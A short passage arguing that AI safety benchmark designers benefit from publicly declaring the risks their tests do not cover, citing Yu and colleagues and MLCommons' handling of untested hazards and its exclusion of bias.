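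This is a good reason not to set a target, but not a reason to keep the gaps private. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list every unknown risk, but argue that exploration can uncover some that fixed tests miss. Other people can also check a declared gap. If a designer states that a benchmark contains no conditional attacks, a buyer whose agent might face them can test for them separately. Without that statement, the buyer would have to inspect the cases, which may be secret.

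Declaring a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it. MLCommons later tested the six hazards that the preliminary version of its benchmark had named without testing, but the benchmark still openly excludes bias.
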